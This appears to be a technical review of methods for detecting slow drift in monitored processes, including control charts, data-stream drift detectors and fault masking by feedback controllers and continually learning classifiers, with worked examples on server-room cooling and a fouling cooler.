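(Σ j·y)² / (2Σj²)

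The chart raises an alarm when the highest score over all starting days exceeds a limit. An engineer who cares only about warming would count only upward slopes.

*The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, a dissertation, compares this chart with several others, including a GLR chart built for sudden shifts. When the change is a linear drift, the trend version detects it sooner than the shift version over a wide range of drift rates. It also estimates the start date more accurately and gives the drift rate, which helps when looking for the cause. A CUSUM can give a misleading start date. On the cooling ramp without noise, it stays at zero until day 25, and an engineer who took that as the start might overlook the controller update that caused the drift.

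A disadvantage of charts designed for a developing trend is the extra computation. An ordinary CUSUM uses only yesterday's sum and today's reading, but these charts must also re-evaluate earlier starting dates. In a three-reading example from Liang and colleagues, a high third reading moves the most likely start from the second reading back to the first. They limit the search to a window of recent starting dates, which must be longer than the expected detection delay. A window of 90 days would be ample for a rise of 0.01 °C a day but too short for a rise of 0.001 °C a day.

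Statisticians have compared control charts on trends since at least 1991, when *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* covered the Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts. *Adaptive EWMA procedures for monitoring processes subject to linear drifts* favours an EWMA with a variable weight to catch drifts such as tool wear. *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts* (Han and Tsung, 2005) favours a GLR chart on theoretical grounds for nearly all changes that settle at a steady value, provided that false alarms are very rare. But in its simulations, with a mean of 870 readings between false alarms, CUSUM detected a shift that grew from 1 to 1.25 standard deviations in 7.8 readings on average, while the GLR chart took more than 9. For a shift a quarter of that size, both took about 94 readings.

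Some of the published improvements come from unfair comparisons. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (Knoth, Woodall and colleagues, 2021) reviews charts that feed the output of one chart into another, such as a double EWMA, which smooths the readings twice. Researchers had usually tested these charts on changes that began as soon as monitoring did. This favours charts that give old readings more weight than new ones, because there are no earlier normal readings to dilute the change. A learning controller, however, could begin to drift at any time. When Knoth and colleagues tested later changes and tuned the ordinary charts properly, the added complexity brought no benefit. Knoth nevertheless thinks that GLR charts deserve more routine use.

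If a plant uses only simple alarms, adding a properly tuned CUSUM or EWMA chart with a fixed baseline will probably bring most of the available improvement. A GLR chart is worth the extra computation when the speed of the drift could vary widely, or when engineers need to know when it began. The Page-Hinkley test and ADWIN, which programs use to monitor data streams, also check for changes in an average.

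### When the baseline is only an estimate

The calculations so far assumed the engineer knows the normal mean exactly. A mean estimated from 25 independent days has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.1 °C in the server room. If the recorded mean is 0.1 °C too low, normal operation registers on the CUSUM as a small upward shift, and false alarms come about every 200 days instead of every 931. If it is 0.1 °C too high, the alarm comes about 10 days late on the ramp of 0.01 °C per day and 100 days late on the ramp of 0.001 °C per day. Either delay uses up an extra 0.1 °C of margin, so very slow drift loses some of the advantage of using up less margin before the alarm.

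A longer baseline reduces the error but includes more of any drift. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 standard deviations takes 400 independent days. If the controller is already warming the room by 0.01 °C a day, even a 30-day baseline averages about 0.15 °C above the starting temperature, which delays the alarm by about 15 days. Recording the baseline before the controller starts learning would avoid this.

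The standard deviation is also an estimate. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the usual estimate from 25 small samples is too low about half the time and more than 10% too low about one time in ten. A low estimate makes the limits too tight. The chapter describes a correction by Gandy and Kvaløy, which repeatedly resamples the baseline data to estimate how much the false-alarm rate could vary, then widens the limits to allow for it. In an example with 100 baseline readings, the correction raises the EWMA multiplier L from 2.938 to 3.384, which should keep the mean time to a false alarm at or above 465 readings in 90% of cases.

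The chapter reports that the wider limits only slightly slow the detection of a shift. It illustrates this with a single simulated run, which is weak evidence about the average delay. On the noise-free cooling ramp, the wider limits would delay the alarm by about a week if the baseline estimates were correct. That delay is probably acceptable in return for fewer false alarms.

### Readings that depend on one another

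The cooling example also assumed that each day's variation is independent of the previous day's. But heatwaves last several days, and plant sensors often report every few minutes, so one high reading tends to follow another, a pattern called autocorrelation. In a simple model, each deviation from the mean is a fraction φ of the previous deviation plus new random variation.

If φ = 0.5, the variance of a long sum is (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) = 3 times as large as for independent readings. A CUSUM designed for independent readings will therefore signal drift during ordinary warm spells. By a rough calculation, it would give a false alarm in the server room every few weeks instead of every two and a half years.

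A common remedy is to forecast each reading from earlier ones and chart the forecast errors, which are roughly independent if the model is good. However, the forecast follows part of the drift. With φ = 0.5, if yesterday's reading was 1 °C above the baseline, today's forecast is 0.5 °C above it, so a lasting rise of 1 °C leaves an average error of only 0.5 °C. With φ = 1, the forecast equals yesterday's reading, and the errors are the same daily differences that a rate-of-change alarm uses.

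For smaller φ, the errors still grow on a ramp, but more slowly than the readings do. Their slope is (1 − φ)s, and their standard deviation is √(1 − φ²) times that of the readings. With these values, the earlier formula gives a first-order delay [(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)]^(1/3) times as long. In the cooling example, the delay increases from 47 days to about 68 with φ = 0.5, and to about 125 with φ = 0.9. Taking readings more often may therefore help much less than it would if the readings were independent.

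In Han and Tsung's simulations, a CUSUM chart took an average of 128 readings to detect a shift that began at one standard deviation and faded to a quarter of that, but only about 8 to detect one that grew to 1.25 standard deviations. A Cuscore chart, which weights readings by an expected pattern of change, detected the fading shift in an average of 69 readings when given the correct pattern. When given the growing pattern instead, it took 160, longer than the CUSUM. Han and Tsung note that feedback control can also turn a constant fault into a changing signal, because the controller compensates for part of the fault.

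### Many variables at once

Charting more variables gives more chances to find a problem, but also more false alarms. The commercial data-centre controller described earlier had around 80 inputs. If an engineer ran an upward CUSUM on each, with one false alarm every 931 days per chart, the 80 charts together would produce a false alarm about every 12 days, assuming the inputs were independent. Raising h from 5 to about 9.4 would reduce the combined rate to one every 931 days. On the cooling ramp without noise, the alarm would then come on day 56 instead of day 47, which is a small delay for covering 80 variables. Correlated inputs or incorrect baselines would change these figures.

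Separate charts can miss a change that is small in each variable but present in many. For a joint chart, the divergence becomes ½δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, where δ is the vector of changes in the means and Σ is the covariance matrix. If the readings of 20 sensors all rise by 0.01 °C a day and their noise is independent, the first-order delay falls from 47 days to about 17. But sensors in one room are exposed to the same weather and load, so their readings are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the delay is about 38 days, roughly the same as with two independent sensors.

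A joint chart can also reveal a local hot spot that a room average would hide. With the same correlations, a drift at a single sensor also takes about 38 days to detect, because the other 19 sensors show how much of the day's variation the whole room shares. These delays assume that the engineer knows which sensors will drift. *GLR Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean Vector or the Dispersion* describes a chart that does not need this assumption because it estimates all the means from the data. When it raises an alarm, it also gives the likely starting date and the new means, which helps staff find the affected sensors. Because it considers every possible combination of changes, it needs a higher alarm limit and will usually be slower than a chart designed for the combination that occurs. It also needs good estimates of the correlations between all 190 pairs of sensors, and some of these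 estimates will be wrong if the baseline is short.

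## How well do data-stream drift detectors handle gradual change?

Drift detectors for data streams often lack the recorded baseline that a control chart needs, so they build a reference from the stream itself. Most of them monitor a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories such as fraudulent and legitimate. When the true answer arrives, the detector records a 1 for a wrong prediction or a 0 for a right one, then checks whether errors have become more frequent. If errors increase slowly, some of the increase can become part of the reference before the detector reacts.

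### How five detectors decide

Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in *Learning with Drift Detection*. DDM calculates the error rate p over all i examples so far and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It stores the values of p and s from the point where p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min. It then trains a new model on the examples received since the warning.

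The stored minimum is nearly a fixed reference, but DDM averages the error rate p over the whole record, so old successes dilute new errors. Suppose the error rate is 20% for 1,000 examples and then jumps to 30%. Ignoring random variation, DDM signals drift about 360 examples after the jump. If the jump came after 10,000 examples at 20%, DDM would need about 880. If the rate instead stays at 20% for 1,000 examples and then climbs to 30% over the next 1,000, the signal comes about 1,100 examples after the climb begins, when the change is already complete. The start of a slow climb can also set a new minimum, because s shrinks as examples accumulate, though the effect is small here.

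Gama and colleagues used eight artificial data sets, only one of which changed gradually. On that one, DDM cut a decision tree's final error from 20.5% to 10.9%, but it barely helped a neural network and had no effect on a simpler linear model.

EDDM, a variant of DDM, measures the spacing between errors, which averages five examples at an error rate of 20%. According to Khan and Sadaoui's *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), EDDM tracks the mean spacing plus two standard deviations and stores the highest value reached. It warns when the current value falls below 95% of that maximum and signals drift below 90%. If errors are independent, a rise in the error rate from 20% to about 22% is enough to signal drift once the running average reflects it. A gradual change moves that average slowly, as in DDM. A chance run of few errors can also raise the maximum and cause a false alarm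 later. Khan and Sadaoui rate EDDM better than DDM for moderately paced changes but worse for sudden ones, and they consider it sensitive to noise.

The Page-Hinkley test is a close relative of CUSUM. It adds up the amount by which each value exceeds the mean so far, less a small allowance, and signals drift when the sum has risen far enough above its lowest point. The mean so far includes the drift. If a ramp of s per step follows N quiet observations, then after n steps the latest value exceeds the running mean by

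sn[1 − n/(2(N + n))]

When a signal begins to ramp, its running mean at first rises by only a tiny fraction of the signal's rise, but that fraction approaches half if the ramp continues long enough. The gap between the signal and the running mean still keeps growing, whereas the gap between the signal and an exponentially weighted baseline settles at a constant value.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent values and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. It signals drift if the two means differ by more than a bound, then drops the oldest data. For parts of n₀ and n₁ values in a window of n, a standard form of the bound is

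ε = √[(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ)/2]

where δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With 1,000 values, equal halves and δ = 0.002, the bound is √(0.004 × 14.5/2) = 0.17, or 17 percentage points. If the error rate jumps from 20% to 40% halfway through the window, the halves differ by 20 points and ADWIN signals drift. If the rate climbs steadily from 20% to 40% across the window, the halves average 25% and 35%, and it does not. Other splits do not help, because on a straight ramp the two parts always differ by half the total rise, and the bound is lowest for equal halves.

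A longer window would eventually reveal the climb. If the error rate keeps rising at the same pace, ADWIN signals drift after about 1,440 examples, when the rate has risen by 29 points. If the climb is ten times slower, ADWIN needs about 6,900 examples, but the rate has risen by only 14 points. ADWIN therefore detects slower change after a smaller rise in error, as control charts did, provided that its window can keep growing.

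KSWIN compares two samples of values, typically the latest 30 and another 30 drawn at random from the 70 before them. It finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions and signals drift if that gap exceeds a threshold, about 0.42 with common settings. For normally distributed readings, a gap of that size corresponds to a shift in the mean of 1.1 standard deviations. In the cooling example, the recent days are on average 50 days later than the older ones, so they are one standard deviation warmer. This is just short of the threshold, so whether the alarm sounds depends on random variation. The difference doesn't grow as the warming continues, because the older sample warms as fast as the recent one. At a tenth of that warming rate, KSWIN would almost never detect the change. It can in principle detect a change in spread, but doubling the standard deviation produces a gap of only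 0.16.

### Fourteen detectors on altered real data

It is hard to score a detector on most real data streams because nobody knows exactly when they changed. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, shuffled seven real streams to remove any existing drift, then introduced a known change at a random point. The change was to relabel one class, remove some examples of one class, reorder the input features, or remove examples with high values of one feature. Abrupt changes applied to every later example. For gradual changes, the probability that an example was altered rose steadily from zero to one over 500 to 2,500 examples. They ran 50 trials for each stream and type of change, and tuned each detector on the other six streams.

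The table averages their results over the four types of change. Recall is the share of changes detected in time, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. The results do not cover EDDM or KSWIN. SEED and STEPD, the two most consistent detectors, both compare recent errors with older ones.

| Detector | Recall, abrupt | Recall, gradual | Precision, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 19% | 81% | 6% |
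| Page-Hinkley | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| CUSUM | 17% | 11% | 8% |
| ADWIN | 48% | 24% | 6% |
| SEED | 54% | 48% | 20% |
| STEPD | 56% | 46% | 21% |

ADWIN found half as many gradual changes as abrupt ones. DDM's 81% is less impressive than it looks, because a detection counted as correct at any time from the start of the transition until 500 to 2,500 examples after its end. Those periods cover about 7% of all the examples in the seven streams, or 11% if the streams are weighted equally. Alarms at random times would therefore have been correct about as often as DDM's. SEED and STEPD did roughly two or three times better than chance, but most of their alarms were still false.

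Cerqueira and colleagues rank detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall, so their rankings partly hide poor precision. GMA had the best average rank for one type of gradual change because it caught every change, even though only 7% of its alarms were correct. On three synthetic streams, nearly every detector scored higher for gradual changes than for abrupt ones. On one of these streams, ADWIN's F1 was 0.04 for abrupt changes and 0.54 for gradual ones. Detectors had longer to make a correct detection when the change was gradual, which may explain some of the difference.

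Cerqueira and colleagues attribute Page-Hinkley's poor results to "fundamental limitations", but their own results give reason to doubt this. On the electricity stream with relabelled classes, Page-Hinkley's F1 score was 0.02 with the classifier used in the main experiments and 0.78 with a boosted ensemble, close to the best detector's 0.82. The range of settings they tested may also have been unsuitable. In a common implementation, the running sum shrinks by a fixed factor at each step. Three of the six factors they tried would have capped the sum at 10 or less, below the lowest alarm threshold of 30.

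The gradual changes in this benchmark also differ from margin erosion. Each stream mixed old and new kinds of example in changing proportions, whereas a warming server room passes through every intermediate temperature. Khan and Sadaoui call this continuous change incremental drift, and Cerqueira and colleagues left it out of the benchmark. Shuffling the data also removed the dependence between successive readings that slows detection in a real plant.

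### When a drift alarm decides whether to retrain

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, tested using ADWIN to decide when a classifier needs retraining. This single-author preprint covers 3,933 runs with a linear classifier on one synthetic stream and two real ones (network traffic and loan records). Each retraining policy was allowed up to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per run. In the synthetic stream, gradual drift meant a transition spread over 1,000 of the 10,000 examples.

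Under gradual drift, ADWIN triggered only 30% of the retrainings it was allowed when the classifier stayed fixed between retrainings. When the classifier also updated after every example, ADWIN triggered an average of 0.96 retrainings per run, or 9% of the number allowed. In an initial set of 27 such runs, it triggered none. The updates kept the error rate too steady for ADWIN to detect a change.

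For the classifier without continual updates, retraining on a fixed schedule worked much better than retraining when ADWIN detected drift. On the synthetic stream with gradual drift, the classifier's accuracy after the change began was 71.2% with the schedule, 55.2% with ADWIN and 50.1% with no retraining. On the network traffic, accuracy was 90.1% with the schedule and 76.6% with ADWIN, though Dasari constructed only three versions of that stream. ADWIN did slightly better than the schedule when the data switched back and forth between two patterns. With continual updates, every policy, including never retraining, averaged about 77% on the synthetic stream.

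ADWIN's settings probably explain much of its failure. Dasari chose them using abrupt drift and set the window to 500 examples, half the length of the gradual transition. If the error rate climbs steadily over 1,000 examples, the average error rates in the two parts of a 500-example window can differ by at most a quarter of the total rise, apart from random variation, wherever the window is split. A longer window might have worked better.

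The scheduled policy's task was also easier, because it did not involve detecting the change. The policy kept the classifier accurate by retraining it on recent data, which became the new baseline. This is useful for detecting fraud, but if a plant retrained its monitor this way, the baseline for measuring erosion would keep moving.

### Does the answer depend on the window?

Gower-Winter and colleagues call drift detection "ill-posed" because a detector's output depends on the choice of window and, outside simulations, usually can't be checked against known dates of change. They add that a more accurate classifier does not prove that its detector found real drift, since frequent retraining can improve accuracy by itself.

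The argument is only partly right for a steady trend. If readings rise by s per step, splitting a window of n readings at any point gives two parts whose averages differ by sn/2 and whose midpoints are n/2 steps apart. Dividing the difference in averages by the distance between midpoints gives s, so the engineer can recover the rate of warming from any split. Whether the detector reports drift still depends on the length of the window. With a sudden jump, a split in the wrong place mixes old and new readings and understates the change.

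An engineer can remove much of the remaining ambiguity by asking a more specific question, such as whether this month's average is more than 0.5 °C above March's. Someone still has to choose the baseline month and the threshold, and the answer has sampling error. But the answer no longer depends on an arbitrary split, and anyone can check it against the plant's records.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also compared 22 classification methods on 11 real or partly real streams. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did well when retrained regularly without any detector. The type of classifier generally mattered more than whether a detector was used. However, a forest with built-in drift detection had the best median rank, and detectors also helped when the classifier stayed the same. On a stream of insect data with incremental drift, adding DDM or ADWIN raised a simple classifier's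 accuracy from 46.5% to about 52.5%. Resetting it every 60 examples lowered accuracy to 39.2%, probably because it had too little data to learn from. Gower-Winter and colleagues say that drift detection is not pointless and argue for methods that explain how and where the data changed.

### Modelling the change as it happens

*A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (Browne, 2022) treats gradual change as a state with a beginning, a speed and an end. The method simulates 2,000 possible histories of the process, some with a steady mean and some with a moving one. After each reading, it keeps more copies of the histories that predicted the reading well. It signals a change when histories that contain a change outnumber those that don't by a chosen ratio.

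In Browne's test, the mean fell by four standard deviations over 100 readings. The model designed for gradual change detected the start after 22 or 23 readings on average, depending on the threshold. A similar model designed for a sudden jump took 60 to 65, and a standard method that estimates the means as it goes took 53 to 61. The standard method was slow partly because readings from the start of the decline had already altered its estimate of the original mean. Only the gradual model also detected the end of the change, 30 to 36 readings after it occurred. In a plant, engineers could use that to tell whether erosion had stopped.

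The advantage over a well-chosen control chart is probably much smaller. A model that assumes a jump of four standard deviations accumulates evidence of a change only after the mean has moved by two, which takes 50 readings here. The earlier CUSUM, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, would signal the same decline after about 28 readings without noise, and probably a little sooner with it. Browne's model also benefited from being given the original mean and the speed of the decline to within 10%, and from assuming a change after 25 readings on average, which was exactly when the decline began. Browne reports that a wider range of possible speeds increased the delay.

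### Prediction error and distance to a limit

Browne's test used a simulated mean, and the other experiments used classifiers. None involved a plant with an operating limit, and their main scores measure prediction errors or the detection of altered data. A safety margin can erode without changing prediction errors. A predictive model's errors can also rise while the true margin stays the same, for example when a technician replaces a temperature sensor with one that reads 0.5 °C too high.

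Engineers could apply these detectors to the temperature itself, but their performance on classifiers may not carry over. Suppose ADWIN monitors the daily peaks in the cooling example from day 0, with readings scaled so that 20 °C is 0 and 30 °C is 1. With the bound given earlier and δ = 0.002, it would signal drift on about day 480, well after the mean reaches the limit on day 300. Working versions of ADWIN commonly use a tighter bound based on the variance, which would bring the signal forward to about day 270. The CUSUM is faster, at 47 days, because it assumes normally distributed readings and a known baseline, while ADWIN's guarantee against false alarms covers any independent readings within the range. As with control charts, more frequent readings would help less than one might expect from their number.

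When ADWIN does signal drift, it discards the oldest readings, which in this room are the coolest. An engineer who wants to know how much margin has been lost since the controller was installed therefore needs to store the original baseline separately.

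## How do feedback and learning hide a developing fault?

Comparing a monitored quantity with its stored original baseline can't reveal a fault if something keeps that quantity from changing. A temperature controller, for example, holds the temperature on target whether the disturbance comes from a passing cloud or from slowly failing equipment. When a controller or learner hides a fault by compensating for it, this is called masking. The evidence below comes from control theory, simulated plants and classifiers, and none of it comes from a controller learning on a working plant.

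### What feedback removes from the record

Let P be the change in the measured variable for each unit of change in the manipulated variable, and C the controller's response to each unit of error. Once things settle, the fraction of a lasting disturbance that remains in the measured variable is

S = 1/(1 + PC)

The sensitivity, S = 1/(1 + PC), is the fraction of a fault's effect that remains under feedback, where P is the gain of the plant and C is the gain of the controller. If PC is 9, a fault that would have warmed a vessel by 5 °C without feedback warms it by only 0.5 °C. Raising the controller's gain reduces the warming further and makes the fault harder to see in the vessel's temperature.

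Most industrial controllers also have integral action, which means they add up the error over time and keep moving the valve as long as any error remains. For a constant disturbance, this is equivalent to an infinite C, so S is zero. *Integral action*, a set of lecture slides by Boyd, shows that even large changes in the plant's gain do not affect the settled output, provided the loop stays stable. For example, if a cooler loses a quarter of its capacity, the temperature it controls settles back exactly on target.

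A fault that keeps growing does leave a tiny trace. The lecture notes *PI control* show that a loop with a single integrator follows a steadily moving target with a constant error, and the same equation applies to a steadily growing disturbance. The error equals the speed at which the valve has to move divided by the strength of the integral action.

### A cooler that fouls for a year

Suppose a cooler must remove 100 kW of heat to hold a vessel at its target temperature. When clean, it can remove 200 kW with the valve fully open, and deposits reduce that by 2 kW a week. If the heat removed is proportional to the valve opening, the opening after t weeks is

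v = 100/(200 − 2t)

until the valve can open no further. The temperatures for weeks 55 and 60 also depend on an assumption that the vessel normally runs 20 °C warmer than the cooling water and that heat removal grows in proportion to this difference.

| Week | Capacity at full flow | Valve opening | Spare capacity | Vessel temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 kW | 50% | 100 kW | on target |
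| 25 | 150 kW | 67% | 50 kW | on target |
| 40 | 120 kW | 83% | 20 kW | on target |
| 50 | 100 kW | 100% | none | on target |
| 55 | 90 kW | 100% | none | 2.2 °C above |
| 60 | 80 kW | 100% | none | 5.0 °C above |

If the integral action moves the valve by one percentage point per hour for each degree of error, the temperature error is about 0.003 °C at the start and 0.012 °C just before the valve reaches its stop. Both errors are too small for any plant thermometer to detect. Comparing the temperature with a fixed baseline doesn't help either, because for 50 weeks the temperature is the same as when the cooler was clean.

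The plant has nevertheless become less safe. At week 0 it could absorb an extra 30 kW of heat with plenty to spare, but after week 35 the same surge would overheat the vessel. An engineer who calculated the margin from the temperature record, in degrees or in standard deviations, would find no change between those dates.

The valve position shows the fouling early. Suppose its weekly average normally varies with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If we leave out random variation, a CUSUM chart of the valve position, with the usual settings and a baseline from the clean cooler, would signal at about week 8. The valve would then be 54% open, and the temperature would not begin to rise for another 42 weeks.

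Estimating the time left takes more care because the valve opens faster as the weeks pass, by half a percentage point a week at first and two at the end. A straight line through the first few weeks would put full opening at week 100, twice the true figure. Dividing the heat load by the valve opening gives the remaining capacity, which does fall in a straight line in this example.

### Comparing the valve with a model

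The valve also moves when the heat load changes. If the load rises from 100 to 110 kW, a clean cooler's valve opens from 50% to 55%, about as far as nine weeks of fouling would move it. A falling load is worse, because it can offset the loss of capacity. If production drops and the vessel needs only 75 kW of cooling at week 25, the valve is still at 50%, and both the temperature and the valve position look normal.

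A model of the clean cooler deals with both cases. It predicts a valve opening of load/200, or 37.5% at 75 kW, so a valve at 50% is well above the prediction. But someone has to measure the load and keep the model correct. At 100 kW, a load measurement that reads 5% too low makes the valve look 2.5 points too far open, equivalent to nearly five weeks of fouling.

Pilario and Cao (2018), in *Canonical Variate Dissimilarity Analysis for Process Incipient Fault Detection*, tested this kind of comparison on a simulated chemical reactor whose controller holds the temperature by adjusting the coolant flow, up to 200 litres a minute. They monitored seven variables, including the coolant flow. Their method learns from fault-free data to predict the next five minutes from the last five, then measures how far the plant departs from the prediction. In one set of 250 runs, heat transfer decayed by about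 0.1% a minute. The method detected this after 1.6 hours on average, when heat transfer had fallen by about 9%. Five other indices took 2.6 to 9.5 hours, by which time the loss was 15% to 43%, and a sixth never detected it.

Pilario and Cao also let the catalyst decay while the heat transfer declined, at rates chosen to make the two faults oppose each other. In the run they show, both faults began at 200 minutes, the alarm came at 295 and the reactor failed at 1,085. The faults' effects on individual variables partly cancelled, but the relations among the seven variables still changed.

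That sensitivity caused some false alarms. In the heat-transfer runs, 0.93% of normal readings exceeded the limit, or about 13 a day at one reading a minute, although Pilario and Cao counted a detection only after five consecutive readings over the limit. Most of the false alarms came when operating conditions changed abruptly. The fouling in these runs was fast, halving heat transfer in under 12 hours. When drift is very slow, a prediction from the previous five minutes already includes most of it, so the detection delays may not scale proportionally to deposits that build up over a year.

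In *A New Technique for Fast Detection of Progressive Faults*, Chowdhury and Jiang simulated a Boeing 747 with an elevator servomotor that starts to fail at 4 seconds. They compared the aircraft's speed and the controller's elevator command with those of a fault-free model. For the slowest fault, checking the speed detected the fault at 10 seconds, the point at which they considered it a failure, with a false-alarm rate of 32.5%. Checking the command detected it at 7 seconds with a rate of 22.5%. They then predicted each discrepancy from earlier ones, which removes most of the random noise because noise is unpredictable, and the rates fell to 7.5% and 2.5%. Chowdhury and Jiang argue that the better a controller works, the more a monitor should rely on the controller's command, as the sensitivity formula implies. However, they assumed a correct model of the whole loop.

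A simpler model may be enough. In *Monitoring Model Drift in Feedback-Controlled Systems via Efficacy and Efficiency Metrics*, Baldo, Tamssaouet and colleagues fitted a straight line between the energy of the control signal and the tracking error over 100 seconds of normal simulated operation. Later points that stay off the line suggest a fault. When they added a growing drift to the loop, the tracking error barely changed while the control effort rose steadily. With a mild drift, a CUSUM on the distance from the line signalled at about 40 seconds. They kept changing the target because the points cluster in a steady loop, which makes the slope of the line hard to estimate. This may make the method harder to use in the many process plants that hold the same target for weeks.

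Baldo and colleagues added their drift to the measurement, as a failing sensor would, which causes a worse kind of masking. The controller holds the reading on target, so the true value moves away from it. If the vessel's thermometer drifts until it reads 1 °C too low, the controller lets the vessel run 1 °C too hot while the display shows no error. The valve then closes slightly, from 50% to 47.6% in the cooler example, because a warmer vessel loses heat more easily. An alarm that watches only for a valve opening too far would miss this, and if the cooler is also fouling, the two valve movements partly cancel. A second, independent thermometer would detect the fault much more directly than any analysis of the valve.

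### Injecting a test signal

Engineers can also disturb the plant slightly on purpose and measure the response. When the cooler is clean, opening the valve by one percentage point removes an extra 2 kW. At week 25, the same change removes only an extra 1.5 kW. Engineers can therefore detect the lost capacity without measuring the heat load, as long as the load stays steady during the test.

Poulsen and Niemann (2008), in *Active Fault Diagnosis Based on Stochastic Tests*, add a small sine wave of amplitude a to the loop and construct an error signal in which the wave leaves no trace while the plant matches its model. If the plant changes, a wave of the same frequency appears with amplitude a|S|, where S now stands for the effect of the change at that frequency and not for the sensitivity. They multiply the error signal by a sine and a cosine of the test frequency. The averages of the two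 products are zero without a fault and

(a|S|/2) cos φ and (a|S|/2) sin φ

with one, where φ is the shift in the wave's timing. CUSUM charts on the products, in both directions, detect the change. The shift φ can help to identify its cause, since a fouled cooler and a sticking valve would usually delay the wave by different amounts.

A larger wave reveals smaller faults sooner but disturbs the product more. By the earlier formula for detection delay, halving the amplitude roughly quadruples the time to an alarm. A plant that has months to find a slow fault can therefore use a very small wave. In a simulation of a feedback loop, *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) identified the correct model after 400 steps with a test input of limited energy, although the parameters of successive candidates differed by only about half a per cent.

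Baldo and colleagues consider test signals risky in normal operation because they can compromise safety and stability. That risk is greatest when the safety margin is already thin, which is also when engineers most need the measurement. For a fouling cooler, I expect operators at most plants would learn nearly as much from the valve position and a decent measurement of load, without adding a test signal.

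### When a learner recovers before the alarm

A continuously learning program can compensate for a developing fault by changing its own rule, much as an integral controller compensates by moving a valve. In both cases, a monitor that tracks errors can miss the fault because the compensation keeps them small. For example, the drift detector ADWIN triggered hardly any retraining on Dasari's continually updated classifiers.

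In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) measured how this happens in an Adaptive Random Forest, a classifier made of ten decision trees that vote. Each tree stores its predictions in its end points, called leaves, and updates them as new examples arrive. Each tree also has a change detector called ADWIN. When the detector warns of a change, the forest starts training a replacement tree in the background, and it swaps in the new tree if the detector confirms the change.

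A CUSUM monitor outside the forest adds up errors above the normal rate, with an allowance of 0.01 per example. The normal rate is fixed, so a moving baseline can't explain what follows.

Minato and colleagues suddenly moved the boundary between two classes of simulated data. If the error rate rose by 33 percentage points and stayed there, the detector's running sum of excess errors would grow by 0.32 per example and reach the alarm threshold of 50 after about 156 examples. But the random forest learns the new boundary sooner than that, so its errors fall back to normal and the sum starts to shrink before it reaches the threshold.

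To find out which part of the learning was responsible, they replayed the same streams with parts of the forest switched off. Updates to the leaves of existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in excess errors, compared with a forest frozen at the moment of change. The first tree swap accounted for 0.71% and later swaps for 0.56%. For a jump of 33 points and a threshold of 50, the monitor detected the following numbers of changes:

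| Forest | Detections in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Leaf updates only, no tree swaps | 49 |
| Leaf updates and the first swap | 18 |
| Leaf updates and all swaps | 0 |

Even 0.71% of the reduction could prevent 31 detections. A frozen forest would make about 1,320 extra errors over 4,000 examples at this jump, and 0.71% of that is about nine errors. With swaps blocked, roughly half the runs reached the threshold of 50, so a typical run was close to it, and nine fewer errors could easily keep such a run below the threshold.

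With a threshold of 50, the monitor detected fewer than 1% of changes of any size. Lowering the threshold to 25 let it detect 92% of jumps near 33 points, but none below 11 points and only 4% of those at 50 points. It missed most of the largest jumps because the forest adapted to them fastest. The sum peaked at about 33 on average for jumps of 19 to 25 points, but at only 19 for a jump of 50. A threshold of 8 reliably caught jumps above 15 points but produced far too many false alarms once the data contained ordinary noise.

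Other monitors did better on the same forest. On simulated financial data, the Page-Hinkley test detected none of 1,080 changes, while ADWIN detected 1,063. ADWIN compares two stretches of data, so a short burst of errors can be enough to trigger it. These streams had no errors before the change, so any burst stood out, which may explain why ADWIN did much better here than in Dasari's tests. On a real stream of insect data with a gradual transition, the forest's tree swaps also caused bursts of errors, and Page-Hinkley raised 86 alarms for one change.

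Removing the forest's internal detectors and tree swaps restored Page-Hinkley's detections to 913 of the 1,080 changes, but it also made the forest less accurate. After the most severe simulated shift, the modified forest was right about 74.5% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the adaptive one.

The study covers classifiers that receive the correct answer before their next prediction. Few plants could supply the answer that soon. Minato and colleagues list their focus on abrupt shifts as a limitation, although the financial streams changed over 100 to 1,000 steps. They have not tested neural networks, which learn differently.

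The earlier formula for a moving baseline gives a rough estimate of the excess error when change is slower. If the forest corrects 1% of its excess error with each example, and the same 33-point change is spread over 3,300 examples, the excess error settles at 0.0001/0.01, or one percentage point. This equals the monitor's allowance of 0.01, so the sum has no upward trend.

### If the errors have recovered, was any harm done?

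Many classifiers don't need an alarm for a change they have already adapted to. A fraud filter that has learned the new pattern is working as intended, and an alarm may waste an analyst's time. The forest that kept adapting was 24 percentage points more accurate.

A plant is different because a learner restores only what its objective measures. At week 40, the fouled cooler's temperature is on target, but four-fifths of its spare capacity is gone. An objective that includes only temperature and energy doesn't measure that loss.

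Learning can then turn lost capacity into lost temperature margin. Suppose a reward like the one Zhan and colleagues used has penalties for valve opening and temperature, which balance at 3 °C below the limit when the cooler is clean. If fouling halves the cooler's capacity, each degree of cooling needs twice as much valve opening and incurs twice the valve penalty, so the balance moves to about 2.25 °C below the limit. A controller that kept learning would drift to this new balance, and its reward would improve as it lost a quarter of its temperature margin. This drift is calculated, and Zhan and colleagues did not observe it.

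The learner's adjustments might serve as a warning, much as the valve position does. In Minato and colleagues' tests, the time of the first tree swap correlated fairly well with the time the excess error took to halve (0.73 for medium jumps and 0.78 for large ones). But the forest also swapped trees about every 170 examples when nothing had changed, and a log of swaps would omit the leaf updates, which did nearly all the adapting.

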